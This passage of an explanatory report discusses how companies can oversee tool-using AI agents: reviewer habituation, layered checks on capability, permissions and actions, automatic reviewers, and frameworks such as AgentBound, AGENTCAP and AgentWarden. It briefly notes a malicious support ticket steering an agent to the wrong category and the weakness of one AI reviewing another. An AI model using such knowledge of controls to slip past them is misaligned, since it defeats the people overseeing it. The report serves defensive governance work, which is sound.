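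The hardest argument to answer is that people can't review at machine speed. They may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, 65% of the reviewers whose approval rates changed noticeably over time approved more, and 35% approved less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that oversight of individual actions is under strain, and cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

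This is a strong argument against having a person approve every action, but a person can manage 40 permission changes a month. Software can check most actions, although it isn't a full substitute for a second person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that having one AI agent act and another review is less secure than using two people, because the safeguard depends on reviewers having different context and making different mistakes. The company should therefore back up an automatic reviewer with fixed limits, such as a payment cap at the bank.

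An initial consent screen also doesn't let a person stop an agent halfway through its work, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### When is one decision enough?

Some agents change so little that one human decision is enough, provided software enforces it throughout the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a minimal case with one organisation, one agent, tools chosen in advance and no sub-agents. Rules about delegation and expiring access are less urgent there because the organisation controls the whole chain, but the researchers still consider it essential to verify the agent's identity and to have something outside the agent check each call.

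The invoice example suggests a few more conditions. The agent's credentials should be fixed, and the data it reads should contain no usable keys. The company should also control the model version and each tool's code.

An agent that sorts support tickets into eight categories could meet these conditions if its only account can read new tickets and set their category. A malicious ticket might make it choose the wrong category, but the reviewer could foresee that and decide whether it matters. An agent that answers questions from a fixed copy of the staff handbook could also qualify. Either agent would need a new decision if the company replaced its model or gave it another tool.

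### Classifying in layers

For agents that do change, a company could use all three schemes, classifying capability at purchase, permissions at each grant and actions just before they run. In the invoice example, the company would catch the mailbox and the sub-agent at the grant and the stray key at the first payment. It would catch the cloud worker only if it inspected the delivered machine as part of the grant check, and it would still miss the supplier's change.

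The workload could be manageable if software can verify most of the permission changes. Suppose an automatic reviewer flags about 1.1% of the 20,000 actions, as in the earlier invented example, and a person spends two minutes on each alarm. The alarms take about seven hours, and the model update and permission changes take another 18, which exceeds the 20 hours available. But if the approval envelope already covers 30 of the 40 permission changes and software can verify them, the person reviews only the other ten, and the total falls to about 18 hours.

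Published frameworks more often combine two of these layers than all three. Zheng and colleagues combine capability with permission: they grade what a system can do, then separately choose how much autonomy to allow it, from A1 to A5, based on the risk and whether people can reverse its actions. For example, ExxonMobil has a system graded C4 that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, but runs it at A3, under human supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. A system graded C3 that helps engineers manage oil wells runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Both systems are in use, but Zheng and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the framework to future work.

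Other designs combine permissions with actions. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives an agent narrow authority for one session and checks that authority at every call. A message from one agent to another gives the recipient no authority. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, which selects a short list of tools before each session and then intercepts every call. In one example, an agent that summarises documents is told about only four tools. *Bounded Agents*, which includes tests on simulated attacks, also belongs in this group.

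Shajari's design comes closest to covering all three layers, because it separates capability from authority and also checks individual actions. When the agent's model or supporting software changes, the company can withdraw the affected authority until it has new test results, keep only the parts of it that the old evidence still supports, or keep all of it if the original tests covered that kind of change. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

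### Who decides when the layers disagree?

Suppose the invoice agent has permission to send email, but a company rule requires a person to review any message that contains bank details. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound to settle such conflicts. It checks the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and a description of the action's effects, supplied by the service that will carry it out. Each can lead to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest one.

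A manager's approval can satisfy a review and allow the email to go out. But if the agent had no permission to send email, someone would have to change that permission first, even with the manager's approval. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

Letting the strictest verdict win can block more harmless actions than any one layer would alone. If each of three layers independently stops 2% of harmless actions, together they stop 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The company needs someone with the authority to correct a rule that keeps blocking useful work. Otherwise, staff may look for ways around it.

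This rule determines what the software does, but a person must still be accountable for the result. *AI-GRACE* (2026) sets three conditions for deploying an agent: evidence that the technology can support the task; permission under law, contract and company policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one doesn't satisfy the others, so a good capability grade can't make up for a missing permission. In the invoice example, the accountable person should be the agent's named owner at the company, even if the security team handles individual permission grants.

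Nannini and colleagues explain that the model and the agent built on it may have different providers, each with its own duties under EU law. A model provider could therefore be responsible for misleading test results, while the company is responsible for connecting a mailbox without checking the effect.

The owner's power to settle a disagreement is also limited to the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share control. One organisation can act on the whole system only in the first kind. The owner of the invoice agent can stop sending files to the text-extraction supplier but can't make the supplier's checks stricter. The contract should therefore state who can suspend the service during a dispute and what happens to the invoices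 the supplier already holds.
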